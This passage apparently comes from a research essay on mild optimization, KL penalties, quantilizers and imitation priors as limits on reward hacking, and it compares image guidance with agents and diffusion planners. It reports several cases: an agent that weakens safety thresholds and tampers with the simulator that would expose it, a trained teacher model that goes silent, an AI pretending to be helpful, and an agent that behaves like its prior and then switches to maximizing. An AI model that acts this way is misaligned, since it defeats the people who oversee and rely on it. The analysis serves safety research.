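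Other results are less favorable. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that adding a KL penalty lowered both reward and visual quality. It describes the penalty as fragile because a large coefficient restricts learning and a small one doesn't prevent reward hacking. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but made images match prompts and human preferences less well. But in *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which rewarded several qualities together, a moderate penalty of β = 0.001 reduced early reward hacking and improved the final score on the main task.

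So a KL penalty can preserve qualities that the reward omits, sometimes without a tradeoff. The evidence is weaker for values that nobody monitors, since these researchers could see image quality and variety and choose a different β if either suffered. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* monitors more qualities with few resources. It varies the optimization pressure while tracking brightness, saturation, contrast, colorfulness and whiteness, which reward hacking can push to extremes.

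A prior also preserves behavior that people don't want. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that if the original model sometimes gives harmful answers, the KL-penalized optimum does too. Any policy that gives them less often than the optimum does therefore scores worse on the penalized objective.

### The case for mild optimization

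Alignment researchers disagree about whether staying near human data is more than a temporary fix. Some would rather work out what people want and optimize that directly. Others doubt that human feedback will ever be accurate enough on hard questions, so they see the prior as a second source of information about what people want. The railway example supports the second view, because the controllers' habits made up for a serious error in the objective.

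*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for moderate optimization pressure. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that fully optimizes an objective based only on outcomes causes a catastrophe, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their values. In one example, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid has to reduce outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

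They then add a KL penalty. Their prior is a mix of the best policies available to a system that knows nothing about the world or the designers' values. They prove that even with very little information about those values, some objective and some λ above zero do better than the prior. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that some optimization pressure can help even when full optimization would be catastrophic. But the theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny, and it doesn't provide a way to find the right λ.

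Jeremy Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes a way to choose the pressure. Designers would first measure how accurate the objective is in ordinary situations, then limit the optimization to what that accuracy can support. In the simplest version, which Taylor had already worked out, the objective's average error under the prior is at most *k*. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely, so its average error is at most *k*/*q*, and

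average true value ≥ average proxy value − *k*/*q*.

Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and *k* is 0.001. If the top 1% of actions have an average proxy value of 0.8, the true value is at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Choosing only from the top 0.2% might raise the proxy value to 0.95, but the guarantee would fall to 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The designers would do better to stop at 1%. If they improved the objective and cut *k* to 0.0001, they could safely optimize harder.

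Gillen's own version uses a learned model of uncertainty about values, and it avoids the highest-scoring actions when their estimated scores are too noisy. Gillen argues that uncertainty is easier to learn than values are. A rule as simple as "be less certain about situations unlike the training data" might be enough. The objective could then cover one task, such as running an experiment, without describing everything else people care about. This makes the target "bigger" because many imperfect objectives would be good enough.

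The guarantee depends on what *k* measures. In practice, designers would estimate it by comparing the objective with human judgments on new examples. If the judges overlook the same value that the objective omits, their judgments will agree with the objective and *k* will look small. Gillen's method handles errors in learning from judgments better than errors in the judgments themselves.

*AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, a 2023 follow-up by Gillen's team, further narrows the case for mild optimization. If an agent's beliefs about human values were perfectly calibrated, it should simply maximize expected value, because those beliefs would already allow for every likely error. Mild optimization is useful when the beliefs are wrong. But an agent can also misjudge how wrong its beliefs are, and the report found no level of reasoning at which this problem disappears.

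### The case against it

The most direct objection is that nobody can know in advance how much pressure is safe. In the two-feature example, λ = 4 is harmless if the features are independent but gives a 16% chance of ruin if their correlation is −0.5. The reward rises equally in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the danger.

People can learn something by inspecting ordinary outcomes before they optimize. Out of 10,000 draws from the prior, about 230 would score above 2 on the rewarded feature, and people could check whether anything important looked worse in those. On average, fewer than one would score above 4, so this check works only for mild optimization pressure. That is a reason to stay within the range that people can inspect. The check also depends on someone recognizing the missing value when they see it.

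Another reply is to adjust the objective during optimization. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under assumptions about how the system behaves, designers can keep improving the world by regularly changing which attributes the objective covers. Neth objects that this requires measuring attributes that designers left out because they couldn't measure them. In Neth's more modest alternative, "chill optimization", people stop when things get worse, improve the objective and try again. This requires only that they can tell whether things are getting better or worse. The approach suits public policy, where decline is often gradual. It is riskier with an AI that might resist being switched off, or when the first visible harm is permanent.

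A second difficulty is that a developer who limits optimization may lose to a competitor who doesn't. Gillen concedes that people will be tempted to bypass the limit. In the two-feature example, raising λ from 2 to 3 increases the average reward by half and the chance of ruin from 2.3% to 6.7%. A developer under commercial pressure might accept that trade and then raise λ again.

Developers have some reason to limit optimization voluntarily, because an overoptimized system can also fail its owner. That reason is weak when the objective leaves out something that matters mainly to other people, such as the well-being of a platform's users. When it isn't enough, mild optimization needs either rules that competitors also follow or a use that doesn't require beating them. Gillen has in mind a use of this kind, in which an assistant stays safe long enough to help researchers find a more permanent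 solution to alignment.

Finally, a mild optimizer may build a strong one. A prior over human actions gives this a very low probability, but optimization can raise it by an amount that depends on the method. Suppose building a maximizer has a one-in-a-billion chance under the prior but earns 10 units more reward than any ordinary action, and ordinary actions all score the same. A tilt of λ = 2 multiplies its odds by e^20, or about 485 million, raising its probability to about 33%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 keeps the probability to at most one in 10 million.

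The quantilizer is much safer here, but its cap on an action's probability depends on the probability the prior gives that action. Building a more powerful optimizer is ordinary work for an AI engineer, so a prior learned from engineers might give it a probability far above one in a billion. Gillen tentatively suggests also penalizing plans that gain much more power than a quantilizer would be expected to gain. Designers would then have to define and measure power, and an error in the definition could allow the plans they meant to exclude.

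## What if the prior is only an imitation of trusted behavior?

A policy can stay close to an imitation of trusted people and still do things those people would never do. The guarantees discussed so far assume that the prior gives dangerous acts their true probabilities, which designers don't know. Designers have only a model trained to predict human behavior, and its predictions are guesses in situations the training data don't cover. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable optimizer will exploit those guesses, and that a KL limit may not prevent it.

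### Why a good predictor leaves room for bad acts

Suppose a predictor has a record of *n* people walking past a red button, none of whom pressed it. If the predictor starts by treating every possible rate of pressing as equally likely, it gives the next person a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of pressing the button. After 998 people, that chance is one in 1,000. This is a sensible estimate, because 998 cases can't rule out that a small fraction of people press the button.

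An optimizer that gains from pressing the button can now press it with certainty at a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the imitation. If the people would truly never press it, the same policy has an infinite KL divergence from them. Doubling the number of people in the record raises the divergence from the imitation by only about 0.7 nats.

This is hard to detect from the predictor's training. Training minimizes KL(human ‖ imitator), which averages over what people do. In this example it is only 0.001 nats. The optimizer's penalty is KL(policy ‖ imitator). Both can be small while KL(policy ‖ human) is infinite.

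*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about language models. Pretraining pushes a model to give high probability to everything people say, but it doesn't ensure that the model says only things a person would say.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator called Solomonoff induction. It assigns every predictor that a computer program could implement a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so simpler predictors start with more weight. It then updates these weights on a record of trusted human actions.

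Call the imitator ξ and the agent's goal *U*. Let *E* be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any score *v* below the best that ξ predicts is achievable, the theorem says that some policy π is expected to score more than *v* and has

KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ × ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*v*·ξ(*h*)) + *d*.

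Here ξ(*h*) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The term containing it is the cost of telling a planner when a plan is good enough. The constant *d* covers the code for the planner itself. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.)

To prove this, take any program that predicts people and add an instruction to start maximizing *U* once *E* happens. The new program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. The two programs make identical predictions until *E* happens, so no amount of data from before then can favor the original. When *E* happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's probability is on maximizing *U*. An agent can copy the imitator until then with no KL penalty and switch afterward.

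If Δ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence over the rest of the agent's life. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per action has a total allowance of 69 nats after 6,900 actions.

A quantilizer would have trouble too, because its cap is a multiple of the imitator's probability, which may be far above a human's. If Δ is 10 bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could multiply that by 100, to about 10%, even if no person would do it.

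More training data barely helps, because the amount of data affects the formula only through K(*E*), which grows as the simplest events stop being new. But there are always other simple events that haven't happened yet. After the millionth action, for example, the billionth is still unprecedented, and describing it takes hardly any more code. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

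Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that high-scoring policies are harmful. Their reason is that an agent might get the highest reward by taking control of its own reward signal. They don't attribute the problem to KL divergence itself. If designers limited total variation distance instead, only actions that are optimal for the flawed goal would gain probability, even with a perfect prior.

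### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student and also served as the prior. A separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

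The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned much. They then built the agent so that it could not exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns and so more rewards. A budget of 10 nats was too small to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but the teacher used nearly all of it to move toward silence, with moderate success.

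Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the original Mixtral also gave high probability to more silence, so the teacher could stay silent with almost no further divergence. The researchers then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total KL limit. The 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, even though the KL limit per token had halved.

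GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized teacher, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the original model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the original model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

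With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can produce, every time, something that has a one-in-22,000 chance under the prior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral but was more than 10 nats from people, though they didn't measure that second distance.

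The experiment was also small, with three runs per budget after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that hadn't learned to earn much reward. The silent strategy is simple, but not because it is the best way to earn reward, so the test doesn't support the theorem's claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. It does show that an optimizer can push a real imitator into a simple, unhelpful pattern with little KL divergence.

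### Where other models spend their divergence

Newer reasoning models show a similar pattern in a more benign setting. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compared models token by token before and after reinforcement learning, and found the largest differences at the start of the answer, where training made certain opening words more likely. When the original Qwen3-14B was given such an opening, it was nearly as accurate as the trained version.

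*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examined answers to 60 competition math problems and found that the trained model differed most from the original where the original had the least confidence. In the best case, the original's confidence correctly distinguished a high-divergence position from an ordinary one in 98% of pairs. Neither study tested a flawed reward, but both fit the idea that optimization works by redirecting a model where its confidence is low.

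Some imitators have the opposite fault. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate simulated robots. Far from the demonstrations, the networks put almost all their probability on one action, with no data to support it. If the agent and the imitator both choose from bell curves with standard deviation σ, and their averages differ by 1, the penalty is 1/(2σ²). Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 therefore raises the penalty from 0.5 nats to 50.

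An overconfident imitator therefore leads to a large penalty for new actions, but that penalty forces the agent to copy a bad guess. On a door-opening task, agents kept close to such imitators succeeded at most 20% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for agents whose imitator became less certain away from the data.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains an imitator to spread its probability over more actions where demonstrations are scarce. This made later reinforcement learning more effective, both in simulation and on real robots, so engineers have a practical reason to want imitators that leave many actions open. Leaving actions open helps when the reward is right, but Cohen and colleagues warn about the same trait.

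### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

Suppose one model assigns probability 0.6 to the person sending an email and 0.4 to the person waiting, while another assigns 0.3 and 0.7. The imitator sends the email with probability 0.3, waits with probability 0.4, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If any plausible model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

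If the set includes the true model of the person, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Then

KL(policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(policy ‖ person),

so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. This restores the guarantees that depend on a trustworthy prior. In return, the agent must sometimes stop and wait for help.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent. Over 20 runs of roughly 12,000 recommendations each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or 4% of the time, and no client quit.

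They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time. If *p* is the chance of asking at each step, the sum of *p*³ over all time has a finite limit. But if the half-million models start out equally likely, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how often a real system would interrupt people.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator for a realistic task. The exact calculation is intractable, and the true model of the person has to be among the candidates. Designers must also decide how unlikely a model must be before the imitator excludes it, which requires estimating the true model's initial weight.

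An ensemble of neural networks might approximate the set of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility. The door-opening results add to the doubt, because ensembles were among the methods that failed.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses pessimism without holding the agent near a prior. The agent gets real rewards between 0 and 1 but treats a reward of −*L* as possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted average reward falls to −1. With *L* = 100, a 2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

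They prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that only a mentor can bring about a sufficiently simple event that has never happened before. The second result covers the same simple, new events that cause trouble in the theorem about imitators. But the agent is based on another idealized system that no computer can run exactly.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves, under stronger assumptions, that an agent can approach a mentor's performance while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The agent asks about unfamiliar situations and needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations vary in more dimensions. Ignoring constants, after a million steps the bound on the agent's average shortfall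 falls to 3% of its starting value with one dimension, but only to 53% with ten.

When no mentor is available, an agent could decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) shows that this can work when some situations are familiar enough for the agent to try actions safely. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worthwhile.

### When the imitation is accurate

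Even a perfect imitation can permit dangerous acts that people sometimes attempt, such as Erdil's example of building a maximizer. If one in 10,000 projects in the training data was such an attempt, an agent could always choose to start one with a KL divergence from the prior of 9.2 nats, which is within the smaller budget in the Mixtral experiment. The budget would not limit what the maximizer did once it was running.

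The pessimistic imitator doesn't solve this, because it lowers an act's probability only where plausible models of the person disagree. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers an act only if the people being imitated never attempt it. Designers could choose people who never build maximizers, or remove maximizer projects from the data. But they would have to recognize every such project, which may be hard when much of the work looks like ordinary software engineering.

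Hubinger and colleagues raise a different problem, that a reward may not determine what kind of behavior it selects. They consider whether reward training works like telling a predictive model a fact about the text it is continuing. A reward for helpfulness might amount to "This is a very helpful AI" or equally to "This is an AI pretending to be helpful", because both kinds of AI would score well in training.

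More optimization pressure can't settle whether the designers get the helpful AI or the pretender. Suppose the prior gives the helpful AI a probability of 99% and the pretender 1%. If both always earn the same reward, the odds in the tilted distribution stay at 99 to 1 for every λ. If the pretender earns 0.5 more because it aims directly at the raters' approval, its share rises to about 60% at λ = 10.

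Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards, which limit how far training can move the model from the prior. They also point out that some rewards are easier to interpret than others. Rewarding a model when a cat is in the camera frame selects for scenes with cats, but rewarding it when people find a scene beautiful might select for beauty or for a flatterer who knows what the raters like.

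They think narrowing a model's output through reward training could have one benefit, since the original model says many things no person would say. But the narrowing removes only outputs that earn less reward, and the Mixtral teacher ended up saying nothing.

### Why image priors seem safer

An image prior is an imitation too, and it gives some probability to pictures that no camera ever took. Ordinary sampling doesn't search for them, so if the prior gives garbled pictures a total probability of one in 1,000, about one in 1,000 samples will be garbled.

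Strong guidance can change this. Suppose the classifier gives the requested label a probability of 0.99 for the garbled pictures and 0.6 for the others. The garbled share of the tilted distribution is still under 0.2% at *w* = 1, but it is 13% at *w* = 10. The image prior looks safe at low guidance partly because weak guidance does little to favor the prior's mistakes.

In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are real pictures changed slightly to fool a classifier. The reader suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A teacher who never speaks would stand out in the summary, even if each new silence is likely given the last.

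Image generators also have the advantage that each picture starts from fresh noise, so a garbled picture doesn't make the next one more likely to be garbled. In the teacher's conversation, each silence made the next one more likely, so a few heavily penalized choices at the start determined most of what followed.

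## How does an agent acting over time differ from a sampler making one picture?

An agent makes a series of choices, and each one changes the situation it faces next. A limit that looks tight at every step can therefore allow a large departure from the prior over a long run. People also usually care about the results of the agent's actions, which they may misjudge or be unable to undo. Most of these differences weaken the comparison with image generation, but they matter less for a language model writing a single answer than for a robot or a long-running agent.

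### Small departures add up

KL divergence adds up over an agent's steps, so an agent that departs from the prior by 0.01 nats at each step diverges by 100 nats over 10,000 steps. A coin that lands heads 57% of the time differs from a fair coin by about 0.01 nats per flip, a bias nobody could detect from a few flips. But 10,000 flips of the biased coin give about 5,700 heads, and the chance of getting that many from a fair coin is less than one in 10^42.

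If designers limit only the average divergence per step, the agent can also match the prior at most steps and diverge sharply at one important moment. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats. If the limit averages 0.01 nats per step, an agent can do this without exceeding it after about 1,400 steps of behaving exactly like the prior.

Quantilizers have a similar problem. If a quantilizer chooses again at every step, its cap of 1/*q* on probability ratios becomes (1/*q*)^T for a sequence of T actions. With *q* = 0.5, the agent avoids only the worse half of its actions at each step, but after 20 steps some sequences can be a million times as likely as under the base distribution. With *q* = 0.01, this takes three steps. Keeping the total factor at 100 over 10,000 steps would require a *q* of about 0.9995, so the agent could rule out only the worst one in 2,000 actions at each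 step, which is hardly different from imitation.

This exponential growth applies to disasters that require many particular actions in a row. If a single action can cause the disaster, and the prior never gives that action more than a one-in-a-billion chance at any step, the prior's total risk over 10,000 steps is at most one in 100,000. For a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, the risk is at most one in 1,000, only 100 times as high. Quantilizing at every step therefore protects much better against a single disastrous action than against a long series of slightly unusual choices.

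A quantilizer could also choose a complete plan once, which would keep the total factor at 1/*q*. But the plan would have to include a response to everything that might happen, and the designers would need a prior over such plans.

Like an agent, a diffusion sampler takes many steps, but its steps produce a single picture. A chatbot is similar if each conversation is short. Laidlaw and colleagues note that most RLHF systems treat a whole answer as a single action when they apply the KL penalty. A value of λ that works for pictures is little help in deciding how much divergence to allow at each step for an agent that runs for weeks.

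### Close in actions, far in states

A small change in an agent's actions can also lead it to situations that the prior would almost never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues found this in a simulation of diabetes patients. The true reward was the patient's health, but the proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. One policy's doses were similar to the reference policy's and only slightly smaller on average, but the patient's typical glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range.

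They therefore proposed penalizing divergence between the states that the two policies visit, together with the actions taken there. Besides the language-model test described earlier, they tried this in four simulations:

- In the glucose simulation, the policy chose insulin doses.
- In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was short commutes.
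- In a pandemic simulation, the policy set the level of lockdown. The proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.

The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. The units differ between rows, and both penalties use the chi-squared divergence.

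| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Penalizing differences from the reference policy's actions prevented the worst results in all four simulations, but it did not improve on the reference policy in the glucose and pandemic simulations. Penalizing differences in both states and actions improved on it in all four. This closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the glucose simulation, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. In the traffic simulation, penalizing differences in states alone did worse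 than penalizing differences in actions alone.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it required the true reward, which designers normally can't measure. The method also has to estimate which states each policy visits, by running both policies and training a network to tell their records apart. Running the policies is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world an agent might have to reach a bad state before the penalty could reflect it.

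Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that a penalty on the average divergence between actions can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. A simplified version of their example has a good room, a bad room and a one-way door from the first to the second. The proxy favors the bad room. At each step in the good room, the reference policy has a one-in-1,000 chance of going through the door, and a new policy has a two-in-1,000 chance. The new policy stays in the good room for 500 steps on average, compared with 1,000 for the reference policy, but its divergence there is only about 0.0004 nats per step. If both chances were a thousand times smaller, the divergence per step would be too, but the new policy would still spend half as long in the good room as the reference policy.

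The theorem applies to averages. In this example, the total divergence over the whole stay is about 0.19 nats however rare the exits are, so a limit on the total would count the change. More generally, an agent's outcomes depend only on its actions and its surroundings, so the divergence between two policies' outcomes can't exceed the total divergence between their actions. But a strict limit on the total would also restrict thousands of harmless changes.

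Comparing states doesn't remove the problem of heavy-tailed errors, since KL divergence has the same weakness there, as Kwa and colleagues point out.

### What the prior covers

In image generation, the sampler's output is the picture people care about, so a prior over pictures applies directly to the result. For an agent, designers have to choose whether to define the prior over actions, plans or outcomes.

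When a language model writes an answer, its "state" is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that in this special case, the KL divergence between actions equals the KL divergence between visited states. The comparison with pictures therefore holds up well for a single answer, as long as people care only about the text itself.

They expect the two divergences to differ more as language models hold longer conversations and use tools. A command that deletes old files may be routine on one computer and disastrous on another. If nothing in the text shows which computer it is, a prior over text gives the command the same probability in both cases.

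A prior over plans covers the expected consequences as well as the actions. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner with this kind of prior. It represents a plan as a table in which each column lists the state and action at one moment. It starts with a table of random numbers and removes noise from all the columns together, much as an image generator does with pixels.

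Each denoising step uses only nearby columns, so the plan's pieces stay familiar, but the plan as a whole may not. Diffuser, trained only on straight paths, could join two of them into a V-shaped path that was not in its training data. This is useful in a maze, but a harmful plan can also be made of familiar pieces, as when a fraud consists entirely of ordinary-looking payments.

A prior over outcomes has the opposite gap, because it allows strange actions if the recorded results look normal. Suppose the glucose simulation recorded only a sensor's reading. A policy that tampered with the sensor could then match the reference policy's recorded outcomes while the patient got sicker. Designers have to decide which outcomes to record, and they may omit the same things that the reward omits.

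### Plans that pass through walls

In the 2022 debate, Cannell expected an overoptimized diffusion planner to fail harmlessly, while a critic warned that tree search exploits errors in its model of the world. Researchers have since found versions of this problem in diffusion planners too.

Janner and colleagues observed that when a powerful optimizer searches a learned model of the world, its plans often look more like adversarial examples than good plans. They designed Diffuser partly to avoid this problem. Diffuser generates plans by guided sampling, the same way guided image generators produce pictures.

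Putting Diffuser inside a conventional optimizer instead did no better than random. This fits the critic's warning, but exploiting the model may not be the whole explanation. In single-goal mazes, the same optimizer averaged only 16 even with a perfect model of the world, while Diffuser scored 120 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

Sampling doesn't remove the problem. Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, found that Diffuser sometimes planned paths through walls. They traced much of this to the network that supplies the guidance. That network normally learns to predict the average final reward of a half-finished plan, but the tilted distribution requires the logarithm of the average of the exponentiated reward. If a half-finished plan is equally likely to end with a reward of 0 or 4, the usual prediction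 is 2 and the correct value is 3.3. They proved that the resulting error in the guidance can grow with the square root of the number of values in the plan, so a plan four times as long could have twice the error.

Their remedy finds recorded plans similar to the current one, then removes any variation those plans don't share. In the largest maze, this raised Diffuser's score from 123 to 152. In harder mazes with a simulated ant robot, it raised a two-level planner's score from 55 to 87. However, some wall-crossing occurred when the planner was given only a start and a goal, so excessive pressure from a reward can't explain all the wall-crossing.

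*Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (2025) treats guidance strength as a tradeoff between following the goal and keeping the plan realistic. It also reports that planners trained with fixed starts and ends often produce poor or impossible paths when the user adds an intermediate goal.

Yang, Lee and Han (2026), in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, worked out when guidance overpowers the prior. Close to familiar plans, the prior's pull toward them has a maximum strength. If the guidance pushes outward harder than that by a large enough margin, the plan moves farther from familiar ones on average, which they call "manifold rupture". In their example, safety guidance was meant to keep a path away from walls and out of a forbidden circle, but the planner produced a path that went through the circle and that no robot could follow.

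Yang and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the safety rule before sampling. Their method builds a map of states from recorded behavior, deletes the unsafe ones and finds the shortest route through the rest. A diffusion planner then fills in short stretches between fixed waypoints. In tests with 100 maze runs per method, their method reached the goal without a collision 98% of the time, compared with 40–50% for earlier methods.

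The fixed waypoints also keep errors from accumulating. With M stretches, the chance of straying beyond the safety margin is at most 2M·exp(−2M*c*), where *c* is the squared margin divided by the variance that would build up over the whole route. If *c* = 1, this upper bound is 27% for one long stretch and 0.05% for five short ones. The proof assumes that errors in different stretches are independent.

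Many newer planners sample many plans without guidance, score each with a value model, and carry out the first action of the highest-scoring one. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, tested this in a maze with 500 candidate plans. The value model sometimes gave its highest score to plans that went through walls or outside the maze.

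Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that at least one contains a mistake that the value model scores highly. Suppose one plan in 500 crosses a wall, and the value model always scores such plans highest. Choosing among 10 candidates then gives an impossible plan 2% of the time, and choosing among 500 gives one 63% of the time. Even with 500 candidates, the KL divergence from the planner's prior is only about 5.2 nats. Like an imitation of trusted people, the learned prior gives some probability to things that would never really happen.

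Lu and colleagues add a second model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Their method rejects the 20% of candidates whose early steps fit these predictions worst, and penalizes smaller mismatches in the rest. This raised the average score over 18 tasks from 95.6 to 97.7.

The critic's warning therefore applies to more than tree search. Cannell was also right that an overoptimized planner tends to produce unrealistic plans, which supports the comparison with grotesque pictures. But a plan that can't succeed can still do harm, because these planners carry out the first action before they find out whether the rest will work. For example, a car whose plan passes through a wall will still start driving toward it.

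### A realistic picture of a corpse

Cannell did consider it dangerous for the generator to work well when the discriminator doesn't, which could produce a lifelike corpse instead of a happy child. In a planner, the equivalent would be a workable plan with a terrible result.

The planning experiments don't show how likely this is, because their rewards matched what the researchers wanted. The traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used comes closer. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars learned to maximize average speed without any penalty, they blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. This did achieve a high average speed in the simulator, but it made commutes far worse.

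Cannell would probably blame the discriminator, and average speed is a bad measure once cars start blocking a ramp. But it was a reasonable measure of ordinary driving, and its flaw became serious only under strong optimization. Optimization pressure can therefore lead a search to impossible plans, by exploiting errors in its model of the world, or to workable plans that do harm, by exploiting errors in its reward.

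Improving the planner removes only impossible plans. If 90% of a planner's highest-scoring plans are impossible, 9% are good and 1% are workable but harmful, removing every impossible plan would raise the harmful share from 1% to 10%. The repairs to diffusion planners described above make plans easier to carry out, but they don't correct a mistaken reward.

This considerably weakens the comparison with images. A user can tell from a garish picture that the guidance scale is too high, but may see no sign of a problem in a realistic plan.

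### Who notices a bad plan?

Erdil and Fernandez doubted that people can judge plans as reliably as pictures. Cannell was more hopeful about AI judges, because image classifiers surpassed people long before generators could make realistic pictures. Perhaps judging plans will also be easier than making them. Cannell added that an AI could spend much more time evaluating its plans than carrying them out.

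That would help most where people can provide reliable judgments for training. People could immediately label the photographs used to train image classifiers, but the effects of a new policy or technology may take years to appear. Even in mazes, the value model that Lu and colleagues tested sometimes gave higher scores to plans that went through walls. A person could catch that mistake by looking at a drawing of the maze, but most real-world plans can't be checked so easily.

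An agent acting over time can respond to what happens, while an image sampler gets no feedback from the world. In its locomotion tasks, Diffuser makes a new plan after each action, so it can correct a small mistake at the next step. But Lu and colleagues warn that an impossible first step can lead to further errors in later plans, and replanning can't undo permanent harm. The comparison with pictures may therefore overstate the danger of small, reversible mistakes and understate the danger of irreversible ones.

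### Where the optimizer sits

The user of an image generator can see the guidance scale and lower it for the next picture. Reward training instead puts the optimization into the model's weights, where users can't easily reverse it, although the method of Jin and colleagues described earlier gives them some control. In both cases, the designers know roughly where the optimization pressure comes from.

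An agent can also search for good plans on its own. In the 2022 debate, Cannell listed three places where optimization could increase: the agent's planning, the training of its planning model, and the training of its discriminator. He thought designers could scale these separately, to some extent. Limiting one doesn't necessarily limit the others.

The newer planners show that a single setting, the guidance scale, can miss optimization pressure. They sample without guidance, but choosing the best of 500 plans can add as much as 5.2 nats at every decision, or 5,200 nats over 1,000 decisions. The designers could at least calculate this, because they wrote the selection step and know how many candidates it compares.

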